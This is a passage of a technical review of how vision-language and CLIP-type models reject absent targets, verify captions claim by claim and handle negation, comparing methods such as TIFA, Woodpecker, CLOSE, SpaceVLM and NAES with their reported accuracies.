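VIRO was right on 51.9% of the frames, which is good for a system with no training on such videos. ViperGPT was right on 23.0%, and a model trained on RefEgo itself on 51.1%. But on the frames where the object was visible, VIRO found it only 36.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the trained model. Its overall accuracy is about the same because it correctly rejects more of the frames without the object. On a measure of how well the predicted boxes overlap the object over a whole clip, VIRO scored 22.8 and the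 trained model 36.9.

### Newer models, and asking first

Qwen2.5-VL dates from early 2025, and its successors reject more no-target cases. Yang and colleagues tested several Qwen models on the no-target cases in testA. The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 3.4% of them, and explicitly telling it to answer "None" hardly helped, so that instruction seems to need a more capable model. Qwen3-VL-4B, which is newer and even smaller, rejected 70.2%, well above VIRO's 50.2%. VIRO uses a 72-billion-parameter language model just to write its programs. Qwen3-VL-235B rejected 66.4%, so a larger size didn't raise the rate among the newer models.

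Even the older 7B model does much better when it is asked separately whether the target exists. Ma and colleagues tested it on RefCOCOg, a collection with longer expressions, after replacing 30% of the expressions with ones from other images. When they asked only for a box and counted any reply without a readable box as a rejection, the model rejected 17% of the replacement expressions and gave the right response in 66% of all cases. When they used its answer to a yes/no question to decide whether to accept the box, 84% of responses were right. This is a very small version of Park and colleagues' proposal, which also checks the target's existence in a separate step, but here the model under test does the checking. It lacks the boxes and scores that show a person why VIRO rejected something.

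Descriptions with one wrong detail are a harder test. In *GroundingME*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 201 descriptions, each with a subtle error about an object's appearance, parts, text or state. Most of the 25 multimodal language models they tested rejected none of them when answering without step-by-step reasoning. In VIRO, many of these errors would have to be caught by PROPERTY, the operator that has the most trouble rejecting a lone candidate. Asking a yes/no question first may help here as well. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, that question rejected between 87% and 91% of a related set of RefCOCOg expressions in which Li and colleagues had altered an attribute.

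## Position three: splitting a caption or an image prompt into claims and checking each

A description with one wrong detail is hard to reject because the rest of it is right, and the longer the description, the harder this gets. A hundred-word caption may make twenty claims about a photograph, and if nineteen are true, the caption as a whole still fits the picture well. *PROVE* (Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) objects that a single score for a paragraph can obscure one false clause among the true ones. One false clause can also give an otherwise accurate paragraph a low score.

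Supporters of this position split the text into claims small enough to be either true or false, and check each one against the image. This shows which claims failed, such as when an image generator draws the right objects but gets a colour wrong. The share of claims that are true is also easier to interpret than a similarity score. Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) note in *Davidsonian Scene Graph* that a CLIP similarity of 0.3 is low for a realistic image but high for pixel art.

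The text can be a caption that a model wrote for a photograph or a prompt that a user gave to an image generator. The error may be in the caption in the first case and in the generated image in the second, but the procedure is much the same. The main alternative is to score the whole text by asking a strong model one question.

### Turning a prompt into questions

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) checks generated images by asking questions about them. Given the image prompt and 15 worked examples, the language model GPT-3 lists the prompt's elements, such as objects, activities, colours, numbers and places. It then writes two questions for each element. If the image matches the prompt, the answer to the first is "yes" and the answer to the second is the element itself. For the element "wet" in "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", the questions are "Is the dog wet?" and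 "Is the dog wet or dry?"

A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops those where its answer differs from the first model's. This helps with the dog prompt, for which GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, with the answers "beach" and "ocean". A single reply can't match both. The filter seems to work well, since annotators found 7 unreasonable items among 1,000 that had passed it.

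Finally, a vision-language model answers the remaining questions from the generated image, and the score is the share it gets right. TIFA uses the same model, mPLUG-large by default, for questions about objects, colours and positions, and has no detector.

Hu and colleagues tested TIFA on 800 images that five generators had made from 160 prompts. Two people rated how well each image matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIP similarity, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. People also answered 1,029 of the questions, and mPLUG-large gave the same answer 84.5% of the time. When its answer counted against an image, the image was at fault in more than three quarters of cases.

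### Dependencies between questions

Cho and colleagues found several faults in such question sets. TIFA's questions often repeat each other, and experts judged only 65% of them unique in a sample of 30 prompts. Other questions combine two facts. If the answer to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" is "no", the motorcycle may be missing or a different color. The answers can also contradict each other. In one case, a vision-language model answered that the picture contained no car, but also that the car was playing soccer.

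The Davidsonian Scene Graph uses a language model in three steps, each with its own instructions. The first step splits the image prompt into small units, which can be an object, an attribute of an object, a relation between two objects, or a feature of the whole image such as its style. The second turns each unit into a yes/no question. The third lists which questions depend on which others. For example, "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", so if there is no motorcycle, the question about its color is already settled.

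One of their prompts is "a blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors". The table shows possible questions for it, with invented answers for an image that contains the doors but no motorcycle.

| | Question | Depends on | Model's answer | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a motorcycle? | – | no | no |
| 2 | Is the motorcycle blue? | 1 | yes | no |
| 3 | Are there doors? | – | yes | yes |
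| 4 | Is the paint on the doors chipped? | 3 | yes | yes |
| 5 | Is the motorcycle parked by the doors? | 1, 3 | yes | no |

Without the dependencies, this image would get four points out of five although the main object is missing. With them, it gets two.

Cho and colleagues collected new ratings for images from the same 160 prompts. When the vision-language model PaLI answered, the correlation with human ratings was 0.57 for their questions and 0.43 for TIFA's. With InstructBLIP, TIFA's questions did slightly better (0.46 against 0.44), so the advantage depended on the model. The correlations also depend on the raters. TIFA with mPLUG-large reached 0.60 in the earlier study but only 0.35 in this one, so it makes little sense to compare correlations across the two studies.

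The dependencies contributed almost nothing to this result. The correlation with PaLI was still 0.57 when Cho and colleagues ignored them, so the gain over TIFA probably comes from simpler questions with fewer duplicates. But the dependencies did improve the individual answers, raising PaLI's agreement with human raters from 65.2% to 73.8%. They are therefore useful for finding out what went wrong in an image, but can be left out if the only goal is to rank images.

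Even with good questions, the accuracy of the answers varies by question type. PaLI's answers matched people's on about 83% of questions about whole objects and 84% of those about colours, but on only 67% of those about number and 14% of those about written text. Its scores were also too high. The image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 80.5% when PaLI answered the questions and 59.1% when people answered them.

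Neither method easily handles a claim like "a kitchen with no toaster". The correct answer to TIFA's yes/no questions is always "yes", and none of the four kinds of unit in the Davidsonian Scene Graph represents an absence. The language model could write "Is there a toaster?" with "no" as the correct answer, but the scoring rule would then have to change, because it counts every "no" as a failure.

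### Correcting a caption afterwards

*Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to text that a multimodal language model writes about an image, and also corrects it. In the paper's opening example, a model describes "a cute, red dog" with "several other dogs" in the background, and both details are wrong.

Woodpecker first has GPT-3.5 list the main objects in the text, in this case the dog. It then uses questions with fixed wording to check whether each object is there and how many there are, and GPT-3.5 writes further questions about attributes and positions, such as what colour the dog is. The detector Grounding DINO answers the fixed questions by drawing boxes and counting them, and the vision-language model BLIP-2 answers the others. Woodpecker turns the answers into short statements, such as "There is 1 dog" and "The dog is brown". GPT-3.5 then corrects whatever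 in the original text conflicts with these statements and adds the coordinates of the boxes so that a reader can verify the correction.

The main test used 50 images with six yes/no questions each, and half the questions were about objects not in the image. In one version, Yin and colleagues chose the absent objects at random. In a harder version, they chose objects that often appear with those in the image.

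| Model | Random: before | Random: after | Harder: before | Harder: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% | 85.3% | 55.0% | 82.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% | 86.3% | 56.3% | 81.0% |
| Otter | 72.3% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| LLaVA | 86.0% | 87.7% | 73.3% | 80.7% |

The models differ widely before correction but hardly at all after it, which suggests that the corrected answers come almost entirely from the detector. Another experiment supports this. It replaced the model with a rule that always answers "yes", and after correction 79% of the rule's answers to questions about existence, number, position and colour were right. Correction was a large improvement for a weak model from 2023, but it could make a model that is better than the detector worse. There is a sign of this in the random version of the test, where Otter denied about 9% of the objects that were present on its own and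 21% after correction.

A yes/no answer contains only one claim, so this test is also weak evidence about splitting long texts. Yin and colleagues tested longer texts with only ten requests for a full description, and GPT-4V graded the descriptions for accuracy on a scale of 10. Otter's grade rose from 7.0 to 8.5 and mPLUG-Owl's from 5.4 to 5.7.

In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues later built a much larger test of free-form answers, with 10,600 questions about 5,000 images. They split each answer into units like those of the Davidsonian Scene Graph and compared these with the image or with units from a human-written caption, which averaged 136 words. The first score is the share of the reference answer that the model's answer covers, and the second is the share of the model's claims that are supported. Models that gave more helpful answers, covering more of the reference,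 often hallucinated more. A check that only counts false claims would therefore reward a model for writing less.

### Checking clauses with CLIP

PROVE, a prompt-recovery method from August 2026, takes a picture and writes a prompt from which an image generator could produce something very similar. Mallick and colleagues present it as an attack, because people sell good prompts and a recovered prompt could help someone copy protected work. The method needs a long, accurate description, so it has to remove false details.

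A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, first captions the picture and lists its objects. The detector OWLv2 draws boxes around them, and Qwen2.5-VL describes each box's contents in detail. A set of fixed rules, with no language model involved, splits these descriptions into clauses. CLIP then compares each clause $c$ with the cropped region $x$ it describes, and PROVE keeps the clause if

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,\ c)\ \ge\ \mathrm{sim}(x,\ \text{label})-0.03$$

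where the label is the bare name of the object. In an invented example, a crop has a similarity of 0.26 to "dog", 0.25 to "dog with dark eyes" and 0.21 to "dog with a red collar". The threshold is 0.23, so the dark eyes stay and the red collar goes. If no clause passes, only the word "dog" remains. The margin is there because CLIP's similarity tends to fall as a text becomes longer and more specific, even when the text is true.

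This comparison is more reliable than comparing a whole paragraph with a whole picture, but CLIP's weaknesses remain. The recovered prompt for a photograph of a dog in shallow water contains the phrases "no text" and "no specific shape", which read like region descriptions and so presumably passed the test. Mallick and colleagues do not rely on CLIP for numbers and positions. They calculate these from the detector's boxes without a further check, so a duplicate box can become a false count. This may be why the prompt for a bedroom mentions a ceiling fan and later "two fans". The overall caption also enters the prompt unchecked.

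PROVE was evaluated by generating new images from the recovered prompts and measuring how similar they were to the originals. On 100 COCO photographs, with the generator FLUX.1, PROVE scored 0.66 on a standard measure of image similarity, while a plain description from a vision-language model scored 0.58. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 the scores were closer, at 0.62 for PROVE and 0.60 for the plain description, and on 100 art-style images the plain description was slightly ahead (0.63 against 0.61). These scores reflect the whole method, including its detailed descriptions of each region, so they don't show how many false clauses the check removed.

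### Asking a model about its own words

Woodpecker uses other models to correct a caption. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) found that this may be unnecessary, because a model can often identify its own errors when asked about them. Wang and Lai asked models "Is there a *X* in this image?" about objects the models had wrongly mentioned in their captions. The models answered no for between 44% and 62% of these objects.

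CLOSE, from November 2026, puts this question to the model while it is writing. Whenever the caption mentions a new kind of object, the model receives the image and the question, without the caption so far, and CLOSE reads off the probability $p$ of a "yes". A fixed cut-off for $p$ would not work across models. To refuse 35% of all mentions, it would have to be 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. CLOSE therefore uses ranks. It keeps a memory of earlier mentions and calculates the risk of a new one as

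$$r=0.7\,R(1-p)+0.3\,R(s)$$

where $R$ is the value's rank among the remembered ones, from 0 to 1. The second score, $s$, comes from the model's internal activations as it writes the word, and it helps with hallucinations that the model also affirms when asked.

Wang and Lai train this second score without labels. They rank earlier mentions by four warning signs, one of which is that the activations hardly change when a plain grey image replaces the photograph. They treat the most suspicious 12.5% as examples of hallucinations and the least suspicious half as examples of real objects, though they used labelled images during development to choose which layers of each model to read.

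The user chooses the share $q$ of mentions to refuse. Suppose $q$ is 20%, so that CLOSE refuses any mention riskier than 80% of those in its memory, and that this threshold is 0.78. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA writes that a handbag is on the floor near a woman, but the photograph shows no handbag. If the handbag ranked at 0.9 on the first score and 0.7 on the second, its risk would be 0.84 and CLOSE would refuse it. (The numbers are invented.) CLOSE then deletes the word, blocks it, and lets the model continue. In the example, LLaVA writes about the cups on the table instead, which are in the photograph. CLOSE also uses a list of related words to catch the object if it reappears under another name or spelling, such as "bowel" for a refused "bowl".

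The methods thus differ in what decides whether a claim is true:

| Method | Objects | Attributes | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIFA | vision-language model | vision-language model | vision-language model |
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | vision-language model | vision-language model | vision-language model |
| Woodpecker | detector | vision-language model | vision-language model |
| PROVE | detector | CLIP | detector's boxes |
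| CLOSE | the captioning model itself | not checked | not checked |

CLOSE is the narrowest of these methods. It can remove a handbag from a caption but can't correct the handbag's colour. It also skips negated mentions, so a false "no dog" would stay in the caption.

### How many hallucinations CLOSE removes

The usual word-matching count gave 440 hallucinations in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions of 500 COCO photographs. Wang and Lai subtracted 127 that were clearly counting errors, such as the word "seated" counted as a chair. CLOSE reduced the remaining 313 to 67 at $q=20\%$ and to 14 at $q=35\%$, but the captions also named 3% and 15% fewer real objects, respectively. Most of the reduction comes from the question alone, since only 84 and 21 hallucinations remained without the second score.

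These results cover only the object types in the benchmark's vocabulary. When CLOSE rejected "toaster" in one caption, the model wrote "blender" instead, which was also absent from the image but was not in the vocabulary. Wang and Lai therefore repeated the test with a list of 21,451 nouns on 500 images from another collection, AMBER. No existing labels covered so many nouns, so they used a multimodal language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the judge.

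Wang and Lai pooled the nouns from three sets of captions, which gave 9,403 pairs of an image and a noun, and shuffled them. The judge checked each image for the object in two separate runs. Neither run was given the set the noun came from or the other run's answer. A noun counted as a hallucination only if both runs labeled it absent (426 pairs), and as a real object only if both labeled it present (6,686). Wang and Lai left out the 277 pairs on which the runs contradicted each other and the 2,014 in which at least one run gave "unsure" or "not an object" as its answer.

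| Qwen3-VL-8B's captions | Hallucinations | Real objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 312 | 5,750 |
| CLOSE with the benchmark's vocabulary | 210 | 4,940 |
| CLOSE with the larger vocabulary | 9 | 4,346 |

With the benchmark's vocabulary, CLOSE removed every hallucination the vocabulary covered, but hallucinations outside it rose from 153 to 210. The larger vocabulary closes this gap, but the captions lost 1,404 real objects along with 303 hallucinations, or between four and five real objects for each hallucination. The judging procedure is careful, although two runs of one model can share a mistake, and more than a fifth of the pairs dropped out.

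Under the same kind of judging, both runs confirmed only 58 of the 313 hallucinations counted in the original COCO captions. In 114 cases the word had another meaning, as when "vessel sink" counted as a boat, and in 74 the object was in the picture or a borderline case. At $q=20\%$, the confirmed hallucinations fell from 58 to 8 and the captions named 39 fewer real objects, which is less than one real object lost for each hallucination removed. The mild setting is therefore a much better choice unless a false object does much more harm than a missing one.

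## Position four: using the extracted negation to correct the model's own score

CLOSE can query a captioning model about its own words because that model answers questions. A CLIP-type model doesn't answer questions, but it can score an image against a phrase such as "a toaster" fairly reliably. Its scores become less reliable when the phrase is negated, as in "no toaster". Supporters of this position therefore see no need for a detector. They split the text into what it affirms and what it denies, use CLIP to score both parts as affirmative phrases, and count the denied part's score against the image.

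### Turning the query away from the toaster

*SpaceVLM* (November 2025) splits the query with Mistral-7B, a language model fine-tuned for this step. "A photo of a kitchen but not a toaster" becomes "a photo of a kitchen" and "a photo of a toaster", which CLIP turns into two vectors, $a$ and $n$. SpaceVLM treats each concept as the region of all vectors whose cosine similarity to the phrase's vector is at least $t$, usually 0.90 to 0.95. A matching image's vector should lie inside the kitchen region and outside the toaster region.

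To score images, SpaceVLM uses the direction through the middle of that remaining area:

$$d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,n$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\alpha=\arccos t$ is the radius of each region. (The paper's equation has a plus sign between the terms, but its pseudocode has the minus sign that the geometry requires.)

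In an invented example, the two vectors are 32° apart and $t$ is 0.92, so $\alpha$ is about 23°. The formula gives $1.19a-0.23n$, which lies 7° from "a kitchen" on the side away from "a toaster". Suppose two photographs both have a similarity of 0.26 to "a kitchen", but the one with a toaster has a similarity of 0.25 to "a toaster" and the one without has 0.18. Their new scores are 0.25 and 0.27, so the kitchen without a toaster ranks first.

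SpaceVLM argues that a single vector cannot express a negation, yet it still scores images with a single vector. It builds this vector from two affirmative phrases, which CLIP handles well, so it never has to interpret "not".

SpaceVLM raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small CLIP on the COCO questions from 39.2% to 66.3%. With a medical CLIP-type model, accuracy at choosing between a statement such as "This image shows Lung Opacity" and its negation rose from 45.5% to 67.4%. With an image generator that uses CLIP's text vectors, the share of images that contained the requested thing but not the excluded one rose from 27.3% to 59.7%. Queries without a negation skip the correction, so their results don't change.

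Ranjbar and colleagues call the method training-free, which is true of the vision model. But they fine-tuned Mistral on small subsets of COCO retrieval captions and VOC2007 questions, and they tuned the threshold for each dataset.

The text vector can also be corrected without extracting anything. Sammani and colleagues shifted CLIP's text representation at every layer in the direction that their classifier had learned to associate with negation. On 900 short queries, the share of first-ranked photographs that fitted the query, as judged by another model, rose from 44.9% to 54.3%.

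### An added penalty

*Negation Matters* (Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) extended SpaceVLM with a penalty for images that resemble the object the query excludes. A larger language model, Qwen2.5-14B, splits the query and also writes a version without the negation, so "a picture with a girl but no dog" would become "a picture with a girl and a dog". A second prompt grades the negation as strong ("no", "without"), moderate ("lacks") or weak ("appears absent"), and a stronger negation gets a larger penalty. *Not Just What's There* had used a similar penalty, but trained small extra modules to set it.

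The extension scores each image against three directions: from the girl away from the dog, from the girl away from the scene with both, and from the full caption away from the dog. It then subtracts the penalty, a multiple of the image's similarity to "dog". Since CLIP's similarities are normally positive, this is equivalent to subtracting that multiple of the "dog" vector from the query, so the extension also amounts to one vector per query.

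It ranked the right COCO photograph first for 30.2% of negated queries, compared with 29.9% for SpaceVLM. The gain was larger on MSR-VTT, a video collection, where the figure rose from 26.1% to 28.9%. The paper gives two COCO results for the three directions without the penalty, 29.1% and 27.7%, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

### Ignoring an object or penalising it

SpaceVLM ranks the right photograph first for 29.9% of the negated COCO captions, about the same as CLIP's 29.8% on the original captions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Know-Thy-Not* that a method could reach this score while ignoring the negation. Few of the 5,000 photographs show both the wanted scene and the denied object, so the negation rules out few candidates.

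They built a harder test, COCO-Confusion, in which every query has its own small collection of photographs. The collection for "a car is present but no traffic light" contains up to 50 with a car and no traffic light, and up to 50 with both. The score is mean average precision, which reaches 100% when every correct photograph ranks above every incorrect one. A small CLIP model scored 63.2%, and the larger models that Kim and colleagues tested did no better.

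One method they compared, from *Seeing what's not there* (Aggarwal, More and colleagues, 2026), removes from the query's vector the part that points towards the denied object. Kim and colleagues argue that this makes the query neutral about traffic lights, so that a street with one and a street without one score the same. That would be true if the directions for different concepts were all at right angles to each other. In CLIP they overlap, and subtracting part of the "traffic light" vector lowers each image's score according to how much it resembles a traffic light, as in the kitchen example. This may be why the method still reached 73.2% on COCO-Confusion.

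Kim and colleagues' own method scored 82.8%. It also removes that part of the vector, but adds a penalty that rises steeply once the image matches the denied object about as well as the wanted one. For a query with one wanted object, the penalty is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-50\,(\text{similarity to denied}\;-\;\text{similarity to wanted})}}$$

This gives 0.38 for the kitchen with the toaster and 0.02 for the one without it. A single query vector can't produce such a curve, because it can only add and subtract similarities in fixed proportions.

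### How NAES scores a caption

Pokhrel and colleagues extended this approach in November 2026 with Negation-Aware Evidence Scoring (NAES). A text model with only about 2 million parameters marks the negated part of the caption and the object it negates. The model also labels the caption as affirmative, hybrid or negation-only, which determines how NAES scores it. About 95% of captions are labeled correctly.

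An affirmative caption needs no correction. For a hybrid caption, NAES deletes the negated part, so "a kitchen with no toaster" becomes "a kitchen", and CLIP scores the image against that. Call this score $A$. It doesn't distinguish kitchens with a toaster from those without, so NAES adjusts it:

$$A'=A+0.3\,(c-e)\,g$$

Here $e$ is the image's similarity to "a photo of a toaster", and $c$ is a reference value, 0.215 for OpenAI's CLIP. The factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and is small when the image matches "a kitchen" poorly. With $g=0.7$, the score for the kitchen with a toaster falls from 0.26 to 0.253, and the score for the kitchen without one rises to 0.267.

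A negation-only caption such as "no toaster" leaves nothing to match once the negated part is gone. NAES instead measures the evidence for a toaster and reflects it around a reference value:

$$R=2c-e$$

If the evidence is 0.04 above the reference, the caption's score is 0.04 below the reference. For this step, NAES compares the object with the whole photograph and 13 smaller sections of it, and keeps the strongest match, so that a small toaster in a corner can count as evidence. This evidence is on a different scale, so it has its own reference, 0.267.

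Take the photograph with a tennis racket and no car, and suppose the evidence is 0.31 for the racket and 0.21 for a car:

| Caption | Evidence for the denied object | Reflected score |
|---|---|---|
| No tennis racket is present in this image. | 0.31 | 2 × 0.267 − 0.31 = 0.224 |
| A car is not included in this image. | 0.21 | 2 × 0.267 − 0.21 = 0.324 |

NAES corrects CLIP's original error. Using $-e$ alone would put the two denials in the same order, but both scores would be negative and rank below any affirmative caption. Adding $2c$ brings them into the range of ordinary CLIP scores. If a caption denies several objects, NAES uses the object with the strongest evidence, as Leong and colleagues' rule does.

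To find the reference values, Pokhrel and colleagues used the detector OWL-ViT to label objects as present or absent in a large set of web images. They then fitted a model that predicts these labels from CLIP's evidence. The reference is the point at which that model gives both labels the same probability. NAES therefore needs no detector to answer a multiple-choice question, but its reference values depend on a detector's earlier labels.

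Reflection also works only for the 80 COCO categories. Piano isn't one of them, so a caption saying there is no piano would keep its uncorrected score. This limit doesn't affect the COCO and VOC2007 results, because the 80 categories cover the objects in both sets of questions.

### Comparing the options

On a multiple-choice question, NAES can replace the fixed reference with the average evidence for all the objects that the four captions mention. If those are only the racket and the car, the average is 0.26. The evidence for the racket is above this average and the evidence for the car is below it, which supports "no car" and counts against "no tennis racket". NAES scores each caption by averaging its objects' differences from the reference, with the sign reversed for denied objects. It then rescales the results to the range of the ordinary scores and uses them for the negation-only captions.

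This assumes that some of the mentioned objects are present and others absent. If neither a racket nor a car were in the photograph, one of them would usually still score above the average and so count as present. NegBench's questions fit the assumption because their wrong captions affirm absent objects or deny present ones.

The table gives accuracy with the small OpenAI CLIP.

| Method | COCO, affirmative | COCO, hybrid | COCO, negation-only | COCO, all | VOC2007, all |
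|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.1% | 39.3% | 6.8% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| SpaceVLM | 77.4% | 50.0% | 71.8% | 66.3% | 81.1% |
| NAES, fixed reference | 76.8% | 65.8% | 68.1% | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| NAES, comparing options | 76.6% | 75.5% | 84.5% | 78.7% | 91.5% |

The accuracy of 78.7% is slightly higher than the 75.8% that Leong and colleagues' detector-based check reached on the COCO questions. But their check scores each caption separately, and the version of NAES that does the same reached 70.3%. With a CLIP model trained on other data, the two versions of NAES reached 74.6% and 82.4%, and Kim and colleagues' method reached 79.5%.

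A detector can still improve the correction. On 505 pairs in which one caption affirms an object and the other denies it, CLIP alone chose the correct caption 69.3% of the time. A version of reflection that uses CLIP's own evidence raised this to 75.2%, and the same version with evidence from the detector OWL-ViT reached 82.2%.

### Where the gains come from

Pokhrel and colleagues added the parts of NAES one at a time. These are the results on the COCO questions:

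| Step added | Accuracy | Change in points | Negation-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image and full caption, in two wordings | 40.0% | – | 6.8% |
| Sections of the image | 41.6% | +1.5 | 3.0% |
| Deleting the negated part | 53.4% | +11.9 | 0.1% |
| Adjustment for hybrid captions | 54.0% | +0.6 | 0.1% |
| Reflection | 70.3% | +16.3 | 68.1% |
| Average of the mentioned objects as reference | 73.5% | +3.2 | 72.1% |
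| Full comparison of the options | 78.7% | +5.2 | 84.4% |

Looking more closely at the image hardly helps until the text has been split, because finding the racket doesn't show whether the caption affirms or denies it. Deleting the negated part mainly helps with hybrid captions. Reflection then makes the negation-only captions competitive, but the model starts to choose them on some questions where they are wrong, and accuracy on hybrid answers falls from 75.7% to 65.8%. Comparing the options recovers almost all of that loss.

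The correction depends on the photograph. When Pokhrel and colleagues took the evidence for reflection from an unrelated image, accuracy on negation-only questions fell from 84.5% to 48.6%, while accuracy on the other questions changed by less than two percentage points.

In retrieval there are no competing captions, so NAES uses fixed references. It ranked the right photograph first for 33.3% of negated COCO queries, up from 25.0%. Deleting the negated part of the query accounts for over half of this gain, raising the figure to 29.4% by itself. Combining the rankings from two wordings, with and without "a photo of" in front, then brought it to 31.7%. The adjustment for the denied object added the last 1.5 points. On the MSR-VTT videos, this adjustment added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

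Most of the improvement in retrieval therefore comes from ignoring the denied object and from a general trick that also helps full captions. This fits Kim and colleagues' criticism of such tests. Pokhrel and colleagues did not test NAES on COCO-Confusion, where the adjustment would matter more.

### When the options change

The gain from comparing options is fragile because the reference average depends on what the other captions mention. Suppose we add two false captions to the tennis question, one affirming an elephant (evidence 0.12) and the other a boat (0.14). The average falls from 0.26 to 0.195, which is below the car's 0.21. The comparison now treats the car as present and penalizes the correct caption, "no car", although the photograph is the same.

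Pokhrel and colleagues tested this by adding false captions from other questions. With six or eight options, the method's accuracy fell by about 9 to 16 percentage points. On the COCO questions with OpenAI's CLIP, it fell from 78.7% to 67.5% with six options and 62.7% with eight. More options make a question harder for any method, and plain CLIP also fell, from 39.3% to 32.0% with eight. Both the method and plain CLIP lost about a fifth of their original accuracy, so this test alone doesn't show how much of the method's decline comes from the shifting reference.

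In another test, Pokhrel and colleagues found clearer evidence of a weakness when they replaced one wrong caption with a false hybrid caption whose two objects are both in the photograph, such as "a kitchen but no toaster" for a kitchen with a toaster. Accuracy on the COCO questions fell from 78.7% to 60.0% with option comparison and from 70.3% to 60.2% with the fixed reference, so one misleading caption eliminated the comparison's advantage.

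The fixed-reference version fails here too because deleting the negated part turns the false caption into a true one, "a kitchen". Then only the small adjustment for the toaster lowers the caption's score. Leong and colleagues' formula weights the affirmed and denied halves of a hybrid caption equally, so a confident toaster detection would lower the score much more.

Pokhrel and colleagues present NAES as a way to improve rankings, and do not claim that it verifies statements. Some photograph will rank first for "a kitchen with no toaster" even if every kitchen in the collection contains a toaster. Weak evidence for a toaster doesn't prove that there is none, and evidence about objects can't show whether a negated attribute, event or relation is absent.

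## Position five: training the model, or asking it directly, instead

The approaches so far leave the vision-language model unchanged and add components around it. Supporters of this position consider that needlessly indirect, because every added component makes its own mistakes and a list of nouns loses much of what a sentence says, such as the relation in "a dog that is not on the grass". A model that understood the sentence wouldn't need the list. Researchers can train CLIP further towards that goal, and users of multimodal language models can ask the model whether the sentence is true of the image.

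### Training CLIP on negated captions

CLIP's training data contained few negations, so an obvious remedy is to add more. Alhamoud and colleagues started with CC12M, a collection of about 10 million captioned web images. The language model LLaMA 3.1 listed the objects in each caption and proposed others that would suit the scene but were missing. The detector OWL-ViT checked the image for both, and LLaMA then wrote captions that mentioned the absent objects. This produced about 30 million captions, and another 40 million arranged as four-choice questions.

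The training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{match}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{choice}}$$

The first is CLIP's usual error in matching images with captions, and the second is its error in choosing the right caption out of four. These are the results for the small OpenAI CLIP on COCO, where the last two columns give the share of queries for which the right photograph ranked among the first five:

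| Further training | Four-choice accuracy | Original captions | Negated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Ordinary CC12M captions | 34.7% | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| Negated captions | 47.3% | 58.5% | 57.8% |
| Negated captions and four-choice questions | 54.4% | 54.2% | 51.9% |

Training on negated captions improved retrieval with negated queries by 9.8 percentage points, but training on ordinary captions improved it by 6.5, so about two thirds of the gain has little to do with negation. The four-choice results are better evidence about the effect of negated captions, because training on ordinary captions made those results worse.

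Still, even with training questions in the same format as the test, the trained model's 54.4% is well below the 66.3% that SpaceVLM reached with the same small CLIP, unmodified. This kind of training also requires extraction and detection in advance, and any mistakes end up in the model's weights, where nobody can inspect them.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities, though it doesn't always. *Not Just What's There* argues that it overwrites CLIP's earlier representations and generalises poorly to other kinds of images. But NegationCLIP, the fine-tuned model in *Know "No" Better* (2025), matched or exceeded the original CLIP at classifying ImageNet photographs and retrieving COCO images. *Is CLIP ideal?* proves that no CLIP-type space can represent negation accurately. This more basic limit would apply however good the training captions were.

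### HANCLIP

A much smaller training run can also improve retrieval. In *HANCLIP*, Le, Durrant and colleagues (2026) used 20,000 images, each with three captions: a true one, the same caption reworded with a phrase such as "It cannot be denied that...", and a false one. The training brings the two true captions together and pushes the false one away. It measures their distances in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry with more room towards the edge to keep unrelated statements apart.

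A second term concerns angles. If $p$ is the true caption's vector, $p'$ the reworded one's and $n$ the false one's, the training also minimises

$$\bigl[1-\cos(p-n,\;p'-n)\bigr]+\cos(n-p',\;p-p')$$

The part in brackets is smallest when both true captions lie in the same direction from the false one. The last part is smallest when the original and the false caption lie on opposite sides of the reworded one.

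With this training, the small CLIP ranked the right COCO photograph first for 30.6% of negated queries, up from 24.9%. Retrieval with ordinary captions also improved, from 30.4% to 33.9%, so again only part of the gain is specific to negation. Overall accuracy on the four-choice questions hardly changed (39.4% to 39.6%). It rose from 6.9% to 10.9% on negation-only questions and from 39.5% to 43.4% on hybrid ones, but fell from 69.2% to 62.4% on affirmative ones.

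Le and colleagues attribute the low negation-only scores to training captions that rarely state an object's absence. Their own rewordings may also contribute, because "It cannot be denied that there is a dog" teaches a model that a sentence with "not" in it can still affirm something, which helps little with "no toaster". SmartCLIP, a CLIP variant for longer captions, gained more on the four-choice questions, but its smaller version only rose from 28.4% to 38.6%, close to plain CLIP's starting score.

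### Why recall is not enough

Recall is the share of queries for which the one photograph labelled as correct appears among the top results. Sammani and colleagues argued in March 2026 that it can't show whether a model understands negation, since it combines finding the right scene with respecting the "no". They therefore had the multimodal language model Qwen3-VL-32B judge the first-ranked photographs of three fine-tuned versions of CLIP, as it had for CLIP itself:

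| Model | Labelled photograph ranked first | Fits the scene | Fits and lacks the denied object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24% | 47.2% | 40.3% |
| CLIP fine-tuned by Alhamoud and colleagues | 28% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| ConCLIP | 26% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| NegCLIP | 37% | 62.0% | 53.1% |

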